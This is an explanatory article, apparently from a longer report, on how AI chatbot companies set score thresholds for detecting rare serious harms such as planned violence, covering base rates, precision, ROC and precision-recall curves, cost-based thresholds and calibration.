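# Operating curves and threshold choice for rare-event AI intervention

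## What does an intervention threshold decide, and what errors can follow?

Companies that run AI chatbots also run software to catch rare, serious harms, such as a user planning an attack. The software gives each case, usually a conversation, a score that rises with suspicion. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the system intervenes by refusing to answer, pausing the account, escalating the conversation to a human reviewer or reporting the user to an authority. Nearly all conversations are innocent. The threshold determines how many innocent people the system treats as suspects and how many real plans it misses. Moving the threshold to reduce one of these numbers usually increases the other.

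### From a conversation to a score to an action

The detector is the part of the system that produces the score. It can be a separate classifier, a model that only scores text. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the company Reflection. It takes in a user's request or an assistant's reply and returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags the item if any of the 14 reaches 0.5.

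The detector can also be a language model. A company can write its policy into a prompt and ask a general-purpose model for a verdict, or it can rely on the chatbot to recognise a dangerous request and refuse. Many companies will want both. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chatbot that the company trains to refuse, classifiers and reasoning models that check conversations, and staff who review what those tools flag. It also says that OpenAI notifies the police when a threat looks imminent and credible. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, this happened more than 200 times in that quarter.

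The choice of detector matters because a threshold needs a numerical score, which a written verdict of "harmful" or "safe" doesn't provide. An engineer can recover a score from the probabilities the model gave to those two words, but Ovalle and colleagues found that with reasoning models these scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold misses many real violations as it removes false alarms. When they allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. The best prompted model caught 66.1%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model that had nearly matched the classifier at default settings, caught 46.6%. Reflection built both the benchmark and the classifier, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

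Monitoring can also use the chatbot's confidence in the words it is producing, which takes less computation than running a separate checking model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two signals on a small model's solutions to mathematics problems. When false alarms were allowed on about 30% of correct solutions, a separate checking model detected over 90% of the wrong solutions, while using the small model's own word probabilities detected around half. This compares the signals directly under the same false-alarm limit, although mathematical errors are very different from planned violence.

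Given a score *s* and a threshold *τ*, the rule is to intervene if *s* ≥ *τ* and otherwise do nothing. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". Changing it does not change the detector. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it does the opposite.

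OpenAI's free moderation model returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds behind the flags. A developer who wants a different balance of errors therefore has to ignore the flags and set a threshold on the scores. The developer also has to check what each score measures. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so a war novel should score high. If the developer is looking for real plans for violence, flagging the novelist would be a false positive.

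### Four outcomes and four rates

Every case falls into one of four groups. A harmful case is a true positive if the system flags it and a false negative, or missed harm, if it does not. An innocent case is a false positive if the system flags it and a true negative if it does not. Statisticians also call a false positive a type I error and a false negative a type II error.

A false positive becomes a false accusation when the intervention treats an innocent person as a wrongdoer. If a chatbot refuses to describe a stabbing for a novelist's next chapter, the false positive is only a nuisance, but the company would be making a false accusation if it gave the novelist's name to the police.

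Counting the cases in each group gives the quantities that people use to judge a detector:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are truly harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Other names for it are the true positive rate and sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).
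- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: true positives / (true positives + false positives).

One threshold produces one recall and one false positive rate, and that pair is its operating point.

People confuse the denominators of recall, the false positive rate and precision. Recall is a share of the harmful cases and the false positive rate a share of the innocent ones, so neither changes when harm becomes rarer, provided the cases within each group stay the same. Precision is a share of the flagged cases, which come from both groups, so it falls a great deal. A false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of innocent cases are flagged. Concluding that 99% of the flags are right is a tempting mistake and a form of the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980.

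### Ten plans in a million conversations

Suppose that a company checks 1,000,000 conversations and that 10 of them contain a real plan of violence. The base rate is then 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

A coarse detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9 of the 10 real plans. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 innocent conversations, which is about 10,000. Precision is 9 out of roughly 10,009, or about 0.09%, so the detector flags about 1,100 innocent conversations for every real plan it catches.

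A sharp detector has the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%. It also flags 9 real plans, along with 10 innocent conversations, so its precision is about 47%. Cutting false positives a thousandfold without lowering recall generally requires a better detector, because raising the coarse detector's threshold would normally make it miss some of the real plans it now catches.

| System | Real plans flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Real plans missed | Precision | Accuracy |
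|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse detector (false positive rate 1%) | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 | 0.09% | 99.0% |
| Sharp detector (false positive rate 0.001%) | 9 | 10 | 1 | 47% | 99.9989% |
| No intervention, ever | 0 | 0 | 10 | undefined | 99.9990% |

A 1% false-positive limit is fairly strict by the standards of published detectors. At the 5% limit in the Iris Content Guard tests, the classifier would flag about 50,000 innocent conversations in the same million and catch about 8 real plans, if its recall for harmful requests carried over to those plans. A 5% limit can be reasonable for Iris Content Guard because it sorts conversations for human review across 14 kinds of violation, most of them presumably far more common than a planned attack. That limit would be far too high for a system that called the police by itself.

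In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that network intrusion detectors need a very low false positive rate to be useful, because attacks are such a small part of the traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with a rare exception at one per thousand. The sharp detector's rate, by comparison, is one per 100,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers discuss false positives in relation to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see the workload. For example, a 1% false positive rate on a million harmless conversations means about 10,000 conversations to check.

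### Precision from Bayes' rule

The same arithmetic works for any base rate. Write π for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. A randomly chosen case is harmful and flagged with probability *r*π: it has to be harmful (probability π), and then the detector has to catch it (probability *r*). It is innocent and flagged with probability *f*(1 − π). Those are the only two ways to get a flag, so the chance that a flagged case is harmful is the harmful part divided by the total:

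precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For the coarse detector, it gives 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999), the same 0.09% as before.

A second version is easier to use in one's head. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of innocence. Among flagged cases the probability of innocence is *f*(1 − π) over the same denominator, so when one divides precision by it the denominator cancels:

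odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × *r* / *f* = prior odds × recall / false positive rate

The likelihood ratio, *r*/*f*, is how many times more likely a flag is for a harmful case than for an innocent one. In the running example, the prior odds that a case is harmful are 1 to 99,999. The coarse detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 1,111. The sharp detector has a likelihood ratio of 90,000, so a flag raises them to about 0.9 to 1.

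The coarse detector is still useful, because a flagged conversation is about 90 times as likely to be a true case as a random one. But only one in 100,000 random conversations is a true case, so nearly all flags are still false alarms.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show that a flag is right at least half the time only if its likelihood ratio is at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the required ratio is 99, which Pollanen calls the 99-to-1 rule. He studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Base rates there run from 2% to 5%, so the required ratio runs from 49 down to 19. He estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6, and he calculates 4.3 from public data for COMPAS, a widely studied tool. With ten plans in a million conversations,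 the required ratio is 99,999.

Better recall cannot raise precision that far, since recall stops at 100%. If the coarse detector caught all ten plans instead of nine, its precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%. Practically all the improvement has to come from a lower false positive rate or a higher base rate. If the coarse detector were run on conversations that other users had reported, and one in a hundred of those held a real plan, its precision would be about 48% with the same recall and false positive rate, even though the detector itself would be no better. A precision figure therefore means very little unless one knows the base rate.

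### Why accuracy is no help

The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. Accuracy is useless for rare harms because a system that never intervenes still gets 999,990 of the million conversations right, which makes it 99.999% accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a milder example, a trivial classifier that is 99% accurate and detects nothing.

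The do-nothing system has higher accuracy than even the sharp detector. The sharp detector makes 11 errors, 10 false flags and one missed plan, while the do-nothing system makes 10, all of them missed plans. Yet the sharp detector finds nine of the ten planned attacks in advance. In general, flagging raises accuracy only if true flags outnumber false ones, that is, only if precision is above 50%.

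Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, write out the reason. Overall error is a weighted sum of the two error rates, and the weights are the shares of the two classes:

overall error = π × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × false positive rate

At a base rate of one in 100,000, missing every plan adds only 0.00001 to the total error, so a training method or threshold that minimises this total can end up missing the rare class entirely. The formula also treats a missed attack as no worse than an innocent flag, whether that flag leads to an unnecessary refusal or a police visit. Feng and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first assigns a cost to each kind of error and minimises the expected cost, though they warn that assigning these costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". The second, the Neyman-Pearson approach, sets a ceiling on one error rate and makes the other as low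 as possible.

Accuracy can't settle the choice of operating point, so whoever makes that choice has to decide which curve to read. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. When harms are rare, the same detector can look excellent on a ROC curve and very poor on a precision-recall curve. They also need to know what the score means. A score of 0.9 might mean a 90% probability of harm, or only that the case ranks above one that scored 0.8, and a policy of reporting everyone above 0.9 is hard to defend without knowing which. Finally, they have to decide whether to cap false positives (innocent people flagged) or missed plans. The quality of the detector then determines how many errors of the other kind occur.

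## Why do ROC and precision-recall curves give different pictures when harms are rare?

ROC and precision-recall curves come from the same scored test cases, and both have recall on one axis. The other axis is the false positive rate for ROC curves and precision for precision-recall curves. When nearly every case is harmless, this difference can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

### Building both curves from nine cases

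Suppose a detector has scored nine test conversations, four of them harmful. The threshold starts above the highest score, where the system flags nothing, and moves down past one conversation at a time. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) describes essentially this procedure, which sorts the cases by score and treats each cut in the list as a separate classifier.

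| Threshold | Newly flagged case | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Precision with 100 times as many innocent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.92 | innocent | 25% | 20% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | harmful | 50% | 20% | 67% | 2.0% |
| 0.71 | harmful | 75% | 20% | 75% | 2.9% |
| 0.64 | innocent | 75% | 40% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | harmful | 100% | 40% | 67% | 2.0% |
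| 0.33 | innocent | 100% | 60% | 57% | 1.3% |
| 0.20 | innocent | 100% | 80% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.08 | innocent | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0.8% |

The ROC curve plots the third column against the fourth. Each harmful case moves the curve up by 25 points, and each innocent case moves it right by 20. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top, and random scores would follow the diagonal. The precision-recall curve plots the fifth column against the third. It is jagged because precision drops at every innocent case and usually rises a little at the next harmful one. Precision ends at 44%, the base rate, because the system flags every case at the lowest threshold.

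AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen innocent one. The list contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs and the detector orders 16 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.80. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate. A common estimate of AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average of the precisions at the four harmful cases, here 0.77. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.3 can be very poor or very good depending on how common harmful cases are.

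Two points on a ROC curve can be joined with a straight line, because a system can reach any point on that line by choosing randomly between the two thresholds with the right probabilities. Precision doesn't change in a straight line between the same two thresholds. In an example from Davis and Goadrich, with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, one threshold gives 25% recall at 50% precision and another gives 50% recall at 25% precision. At 40% recall, a straight line would give 35% precision, but the correct value is 28.6%. The error can be very large when positives are scarce. For a curve they built from a single point, in data with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, straight lines gave an AUPRC of 0.50 and correct interpolation gave 0.031. A published AUPRC for a rare harm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the software joined the points.

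### What the base rate does to each curve

In the last column of the table, innocent cases are 100 times as common but have the same scores. The base rate falls from 44% to 0.8%. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same on every row, so the ROC curve doesn't move and its area is still 0.80. Precision drops sharply on every row except the first, and AUPRC falls from 0.77 to 0.27, even though the detector is no worse.

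*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2026) attributes the difference to the base rate, which affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate. At a given threshold, recall depends only on the distribution of scores among harmful cases, and the false positive rate depends only on the distribution among innocent cases. Precision depends on the number of flags from each class, so by Bayes' rule it also depends on how common harmful cases are.

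All this assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same when the base rate changes. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested what happens when this assumption holds and when it fails, using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to a target. When they added negative cases drawn at random from the existing ones, AUROC stayed the same and AUPRC changed a great deal. When they added copies of only the lowest-scoring negative case, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same.

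A chatbot company could inflate its detector's AUROC by accident. Suppose it tests the detector on conversations that mention violence, then adds a million requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If those requests all score near zero, AUROC will rise, although the detector is no better at telling a planned attack from a crime novel. An AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows what kinds of harmless cases were in the test set.

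### Two detectors at one in 100,000

Two hypothetical detectors operate at the base rate of the running example, ten real plans in a million conversations. Tests have established only one operating point for each. Detector A has a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 0.001%. Detector B, the coarse detector from the earlier example, has a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 1%. We can draw a full ROC curve for each detector by joining its point with straight lines to the bottom-left corner, where the system flags nobody, and to the top-right corner, where it flags everybody. The area under such a curve is (1 + *r* − *f*)/2, where *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate at the measured point.

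| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.945 |
| Real plans flagged, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 33% | 0.09% |
| AUPRC | 0.17 | 0.0008 |

B has a far higher AUROC than A but is much worse for accusing people. If the police visited everyone flagged, they would visit about 10,000 innocent people to find nine real plans using B, and ten innocent people to find five using A.

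On the straight-line curve, making B strict enough to have a false positive rate of 0.001% cuts its recall to 0.09%, so it catches almost nothing. This is equivalent to acting on a random one in a thousand of B's flags. A real detector might well do better than that among its top scores, but an AUROC of 0.945 doesn't show whether it would. Loosening A doesn't help much either, because its recall is still only 50.5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

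So the two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 0.56%, with A better below that rate and B better above it. AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, and B's advantage in AUROC comes from the 99.4% of the range above the crossing, where the system would flag at least 5,600 of every million innocent conversations. Those rates might suit a very light intervention, such as passing conversations to a slower and more careful classifier, but they are too high for calling the police.

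### The dispute over the two areas

Davis and Goadrich worked out when the two plots can disagree. They proved that, for a fixed test set, each point on a ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve, as long as recall is above zero. They then proved that one detector's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in ROC space if and only if it does so in precision-recall space. Two detectors with the same recall have the same number of true positives, so the one with the lower false positive rate has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision. Conversely, the one with higher precision at that recall must have fewer false positives and therefore a lower false positive rate.

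If two curves never cross, both plots and both areas favour the same detector. This holds at any base rate because ROC curves don't depend on it. The areas can favour different detectors only when the curves cross, as the curves for A and B do. Davis and Goadrich give a similar reversal with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, where one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038.

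Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known case for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative ones. The ROC plots were identical. At one point on the curve, the classifier found 500 positives in both datasets, but false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to 25%. They also built two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which ranked many more positives near the top of its list, and this difference was clear in the precision-recall curves.

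Their re-analysis of real software is more persuasive than the simulation. They tested tools that search for microRNA genes, using data with 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106, so choosing by AUPRC instead of AUROC would have meant picking a different tool.

Richardson and colleagues agree that precision falls as positives become rarer, but they don't think the ROC curve hides this, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the curve. In their simulations, the same point on the same ROC curve gave a precision of 87% with nine negatives per positive and 39% with 99. They object to AUPRC, which mixes the quality of the classifier with the base rate of the test set. They tried subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, dividing by it,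 and rescaling, but none of these removed its influence. AUPRCs from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

For people who care mostly about the top of the list, they recommend a partial AUROC, which measures the area only up to a maximum false positive rate (they use 10%). On the antibody data, the gap between a modern model and a crude baseline was 0.02 in full AUROC and 0.07 in the partial version. The idea is sound, but 10% is far too high a limit for rare harms. Detector B would still score higher than A, because their curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.56%. The limit would have to be close to the false positive rate at which the company plans to operate.

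#### What each area counts

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, went after the popular claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem puts the two areas in matching form. Take each harmful case in turn, set the threshold *t* at its score, and find the false positive rate there. Then, with π for the base rate:

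AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(*t*) / firing rate(*t*)]

AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC weights them by the inverse of the firing rate, the share of all cases, harmful or harmless, that score above *t*. This rate is tiny at the top of the list, so a false positive among the highest scores lowers AUPRC far more than one in the middle.

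Their second theorem follows from this. It concerns mistakes in the ranking, where a harmful case sits directly below an innocent one. Fixing any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but fixing one higher up raises AUPRC by more. The nine-case list has two of these mistakes, one between the cases at 0.92 and 0.85 and the other between those at 0.64 and 0.50. Swapping either pair adds 0.05 to AUROC, but swapping the first adds 0.083 to AUPRC and swapping the second adds only 0.033.

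McDermott and colleagues seem right that the choice between the areas should depend on which mistakes matter. They go a bit too far in concluding that class imbalance is irrelevant, because the firing rate depends on the base rate. If half of all conversations were harmful, A would have an AUPRC of about 0.82 and B about 0.96, so B would lead on both measures. When one in 100,000 is harmful, A's AUPRC is about 200 times B's. Rarity makes the weighting towards the top of the list much steeper, which is enough to reverse the order in this example.

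#### Groups with different base rates

The third theorem concerns fairness between two groups when harm is much rarer in one of them. Suppose the scores in the rarer-harm group are true probabilities, so that 2% of the cases scored 0.02 are harmful. As that group's base rate approaches zero, it becomes practically certain that the fix that would raise AUPRC most involves only cases from the other group. A team that tunes its detector to raise AUPRC may therefore keep improving it for the group where harm is more common and neglect the other.

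To see whether this happens in practice, McDermott and colleagues first simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85, and tuned the ranking for either AUROC or AUPRC. In one version, they repeatedly fixed whichever mistake raised that metric the most. In a second, more realistic version, they generated 15 random reshufflings at each step and kept the best. Tuning for AUROC improved both groups together. Tuning for AUPRC mostly improved the 5% group, and in the second version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group.

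They then trained models on four public datasets (income, reoffending, law school and hospital records) and compared groups by sex and by race. AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more than AUROC did when the groups' base rates were further apart, but the results were mixed when the rates were close. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between this tendency and the difference in base rates was 0.905. The effects were mild and eight comparisons is not many, but the direction matches the theorem. A monitoring company whose users differ by country or language would do well to check recall and false positive rates for each group separately.

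#### How the claim spread, and where it stands

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that precision-recall *curves* are more informative on skewed data but never said that the *area* under one should be used to choose between models. The distinction matters a lot here because a reader can find the relevant region on a curve, but not from an area that averages over it.

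*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the older advice. It reports a model on bank-marketing data with an AUROC of 0.916 and an AUPRC of 0.586, and calls the strong-looking results "partly an artifact of the large number of true negatives". That isn't quite right, because an AUROC of 0.916 means that the model orders about 92% of positive-negative pairs correctly, and adding more negatives of the same kind would not raise it. The two scores differ mainly because they measure different things.

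Other papers have moved away from both AUROC and AUPRC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that AUROC does not reflect absolute numbers of errors, so a large number of false positives can have little effect on it. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a competition to detect early oesophageal cancer, accepts McDermott and colleagues' view that neither area is always preferable and adds that neither shows the workload from false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for tasks where the share of flags that are false must stay low, and proposes measuring recall under a cap on that share instead.

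Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, simulated test sets of 10,000 cases to see which area better distinguishes two models of similar quality despite noise. AUROC usually did better. AUPRC did better only among excellent models, with an AUROC around 0.95, and at base rates of 20% or less. This is a reasonable argument for using AUROC early in development, when a team is comparing dozens of rough versions. It doesn't extend easily to planned violence, because the lowest base rate in the simulation was 1%, a thousand times higher than one in 100,000.

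McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when misses are the main worry, as in cancer screening, or when several groups must benefit equally. Reporting users to the police fits neither recommendation. False positives are very harmful there, which favours AUPRC, but fairness between groups also matters, so their advice rules out AUPRC. Using AUROC instead would mean choosing detector B. For this use, it seems better not to compare detectors by the area under either curve.

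### High AUROC and low precision in suicide prediction

Suicide prediction provides some of the best evidence on how a detector with a respectable AUROC performs when the event is very rare. Hospitals and insurers have built models that score patients from their health records, so that staff can offer help to those at highest risk. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, the systematic review *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) found that most models had good overall classification accuracy, 0.80 or higher, but their accuracy in predicting future events was 0.01 or lower.

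*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports an AUROC of 0.861 for a large model predicting suicide deaths after mental health visits. The visits in the top 5% of scores accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths, well above the 5% or so expected from a random selection of the same size. Yet only 0.26% of the patients in that top 5% died by suicide within 90 days, or roughly one in 385.

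Other models with nearly the same AUROC have very different precision. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* reports an AUROC of 0.858 for suicide attempts, which are much more common than deaths. At a threshold that flagged the top 1% of scores, recall was 18% and precision was 11%. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for deaths within 90 days. At 50% recall, clinicians would have had to evaluate about 1,440 patients for each death, a precision of about 0.07%. (This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 146 to 3,904 patients, because there were so few deaths.) Three models with an AUROC of about 0.86 therefore had precisions of 11%, 0.26% and 0.07%. The thresholds and populations differed, but a reader who saw only the AUROCs could not tell these models apart.

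*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and about 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Pooled AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the outcome and the type of study. False positive rates were between 5% and 9%, and precision was between 6% and 17%.

Those precisions come from populations with fairly high base rates, between 0.7% and 2.1% a year, and many of the people in them were already patients. Spittal and colleagues also calculated precision for the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year. They assumed a likelihood ratio of 10, which means a flag multiplies the odds by ten and is slightly better than the pooled models achieved. Precision would then be 0.1%. The same likelihood ratio gives a precision of 17% for suicide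 among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that group.

They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. This conclusion calls for some caution because they judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, but the flaws probably make the models look more accurate than they are. The AUROC of 0.93 for self-harm came from studies that compared known cases with selected controls, while studies that followed whole groups of patients had a pooled AUROC of 0.80. A false positive in a hospital also usually leads to an offer of help. If a precision of 6% to 17% is too low for allocating intensive treatment, it is hard to see how a much lower precision could justify a police visit.

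### What to report for a rare harm

The most useful single number is recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate. The company should base that rate on how many innocent people it is prepared to flag. If it can tolerate ten in a million conversations, the rate is 0.001%. At that rate, detector A has a recall of 50% and detector B, on the straight-line curve, has 0.09%. Reflection already tests Iris Content Guard this way, though at a limit of 5%. Reporting recall at several limits, say 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, would let readers find the figure that suits their intervention.

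An ROC curve can show the same information if its horizontal axis is logarithmic. On an ordinary ROC plot 1,000 pixels wide, a false positive rate of 0.001% lies a hundredth of a pixel from the left edge, so A's operating point is invisible. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to each tenfold step. If it runs from 0.0001% to 100%, A's point is one sixth of the way across and B's is two thirds.

Richardson and colleagues note that areas measured on plots with a logarithmic axis are not comparable between datasets if the axis's starting point depends on the size of the test set. The axis has to start above zero because zero has no logarithm. The sensible remedy is to fix the left end in advance, state how many innocent cases the test contained, and not calculate an area from the plot.

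The report should also give precision at the base rate expected in use, because test sets often contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. Detector B's precision would be 98.9% on a test set that was half harmful, compared with 0.09% in the running example. Converting precision to the expected base rate takes only Bayes' rule and an estimate of that rate. Because the estimate may be off by a factor of ten, a table of precision at several base rates would be more useful to a reader than a single precision figure or any AUROC. At A's operating point, precision is 83% if one conversation in 10,000 holds a real plan, 33% if one in 100,000 does, and about 5% if one in a million does.

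Precision depends on an uncertain base rate, which is also a reason to fix the false positive rate first and work out precision afterwards. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* proposes capping the share of flags that are false, which addresses the worry about false accusations more directly. But a company can only verify that it meets this cap if it knows how rare the harm is.

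### Why no area chooses a threshold

The area under a ROC curve (AUROC) or precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises a detector over all its thresholds, but a company has to run the detector at one. AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally, so 99% of the weight falls on rates above 1%. AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along each curve but doesn't change either area, so neither area can be used to choose a best threshold.

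Choosing a point on the curve means deciding how many false positives to accept to avoid one missed harm. Beam credits the statistician David Hand with showing that picking a threshold is equivalent to deciding how bad each error is relative to the other. At their measured operating points, B catches four more plans than A and flags about 9,990 more innocent conversations, so B is the better choice only if missing one plan is worse than flagging about 2,500 innocent conversations. That could be true when a flag means an automatic second check that the user never notices, but it is very hard to defend when a flag means a police report. The AUROCs, 0.75 for A and 0.945 for B, are the same in both situations, so they don't reflect this difference.

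Both curves use only the order of the scores, so the area under either one doesn't depend on their actual values. If an engineer cubed every score, 0.9 would become about 0.73 and both curves would stay the same. An AUROC of 0.945 therefore gives no reason to put the threshold at 0.9 rather than at 0.73 or 0.2.

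## What must a confidence score mean before a threshold can be set on it?

If each score is a true probability of harm, the threshold can be set by weighing how bad a false alarm is against how bad a missed case is. The order of the scores alone isn't enough to set it. Many detectors produce numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't, and a score that is an accurate probability on a test set can be a thousand times too high in real traffic.

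### A threshold from the costs of the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation holds a real plan. If the system intervenes, it accuses an innocent person with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false accusation). If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed harm). Intervening is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C(false accusation) is less than *p* × C(missed harm), which rearranges to

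*p* > C(false accusation) / (C(false accusation) + C(missed harm))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in a more general form that also lets correct decisions have costs. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 1%, and if the two are equally bad, it is 50%. So it can make sense to act against someone who is probably innocent, as in Elkan's example of refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

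The rule also gives the cost ratio that a threshold implies. A company that tells its system to report a user only when it is at least 95% sure is treating a false report as 19 times worse than a missed attack. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio if they saw it written down. A high threshold may still be justified, for example because C(missed harm) should count only the harm that the intervention would have prevented. If a police visit stops one attack in ten, C(missed harm) is a tenth of the harm of an attack. A company with reasons like this should include them in its cost estimates, where other people can check them.

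Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was. The same mistake is easy to make when assigning costs to police reports, since a visit takes up police time whether or not the suspect is guilty.

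The rule applies to each case separately, so the company needs a trustworthy probability for each conversation. The sharp detector from the earlier example had a precision of 47%, but that is an average over all the conversations it flags. A conversation just above its threshold is presumably much less likely to contain a plan than one with a top score. If the costs call for a threshold of 20%, an average of 47% doesn't show that the lowest-scoring flagged conversations meet it.

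### Calibration and how to measure it

A detector is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a probability *p* of being harmful, a share *p* turn out to be harmful. For example, one in five of the conversations it scores at 0.2 should contain a real plan to cause harm.

The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram. The tester sorts the cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of harmful cases in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

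Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and outcome, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all cases in the bin) × |share harmful − average score|

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for an innocent one. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the case is harmful and 0.81 if it is innocent. A forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards telling harmful cases from innocent ones.

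Studies of safety classifiers often measure the model's confidence that its own verdict is right, which differs slightly from the probability of harm. With only two possible verdicts, this confidence never falls below 50%. A confidence of 98% in the verdict "safe" is the same as a 2% probability of harm.

### Why a good average says little about rare harms

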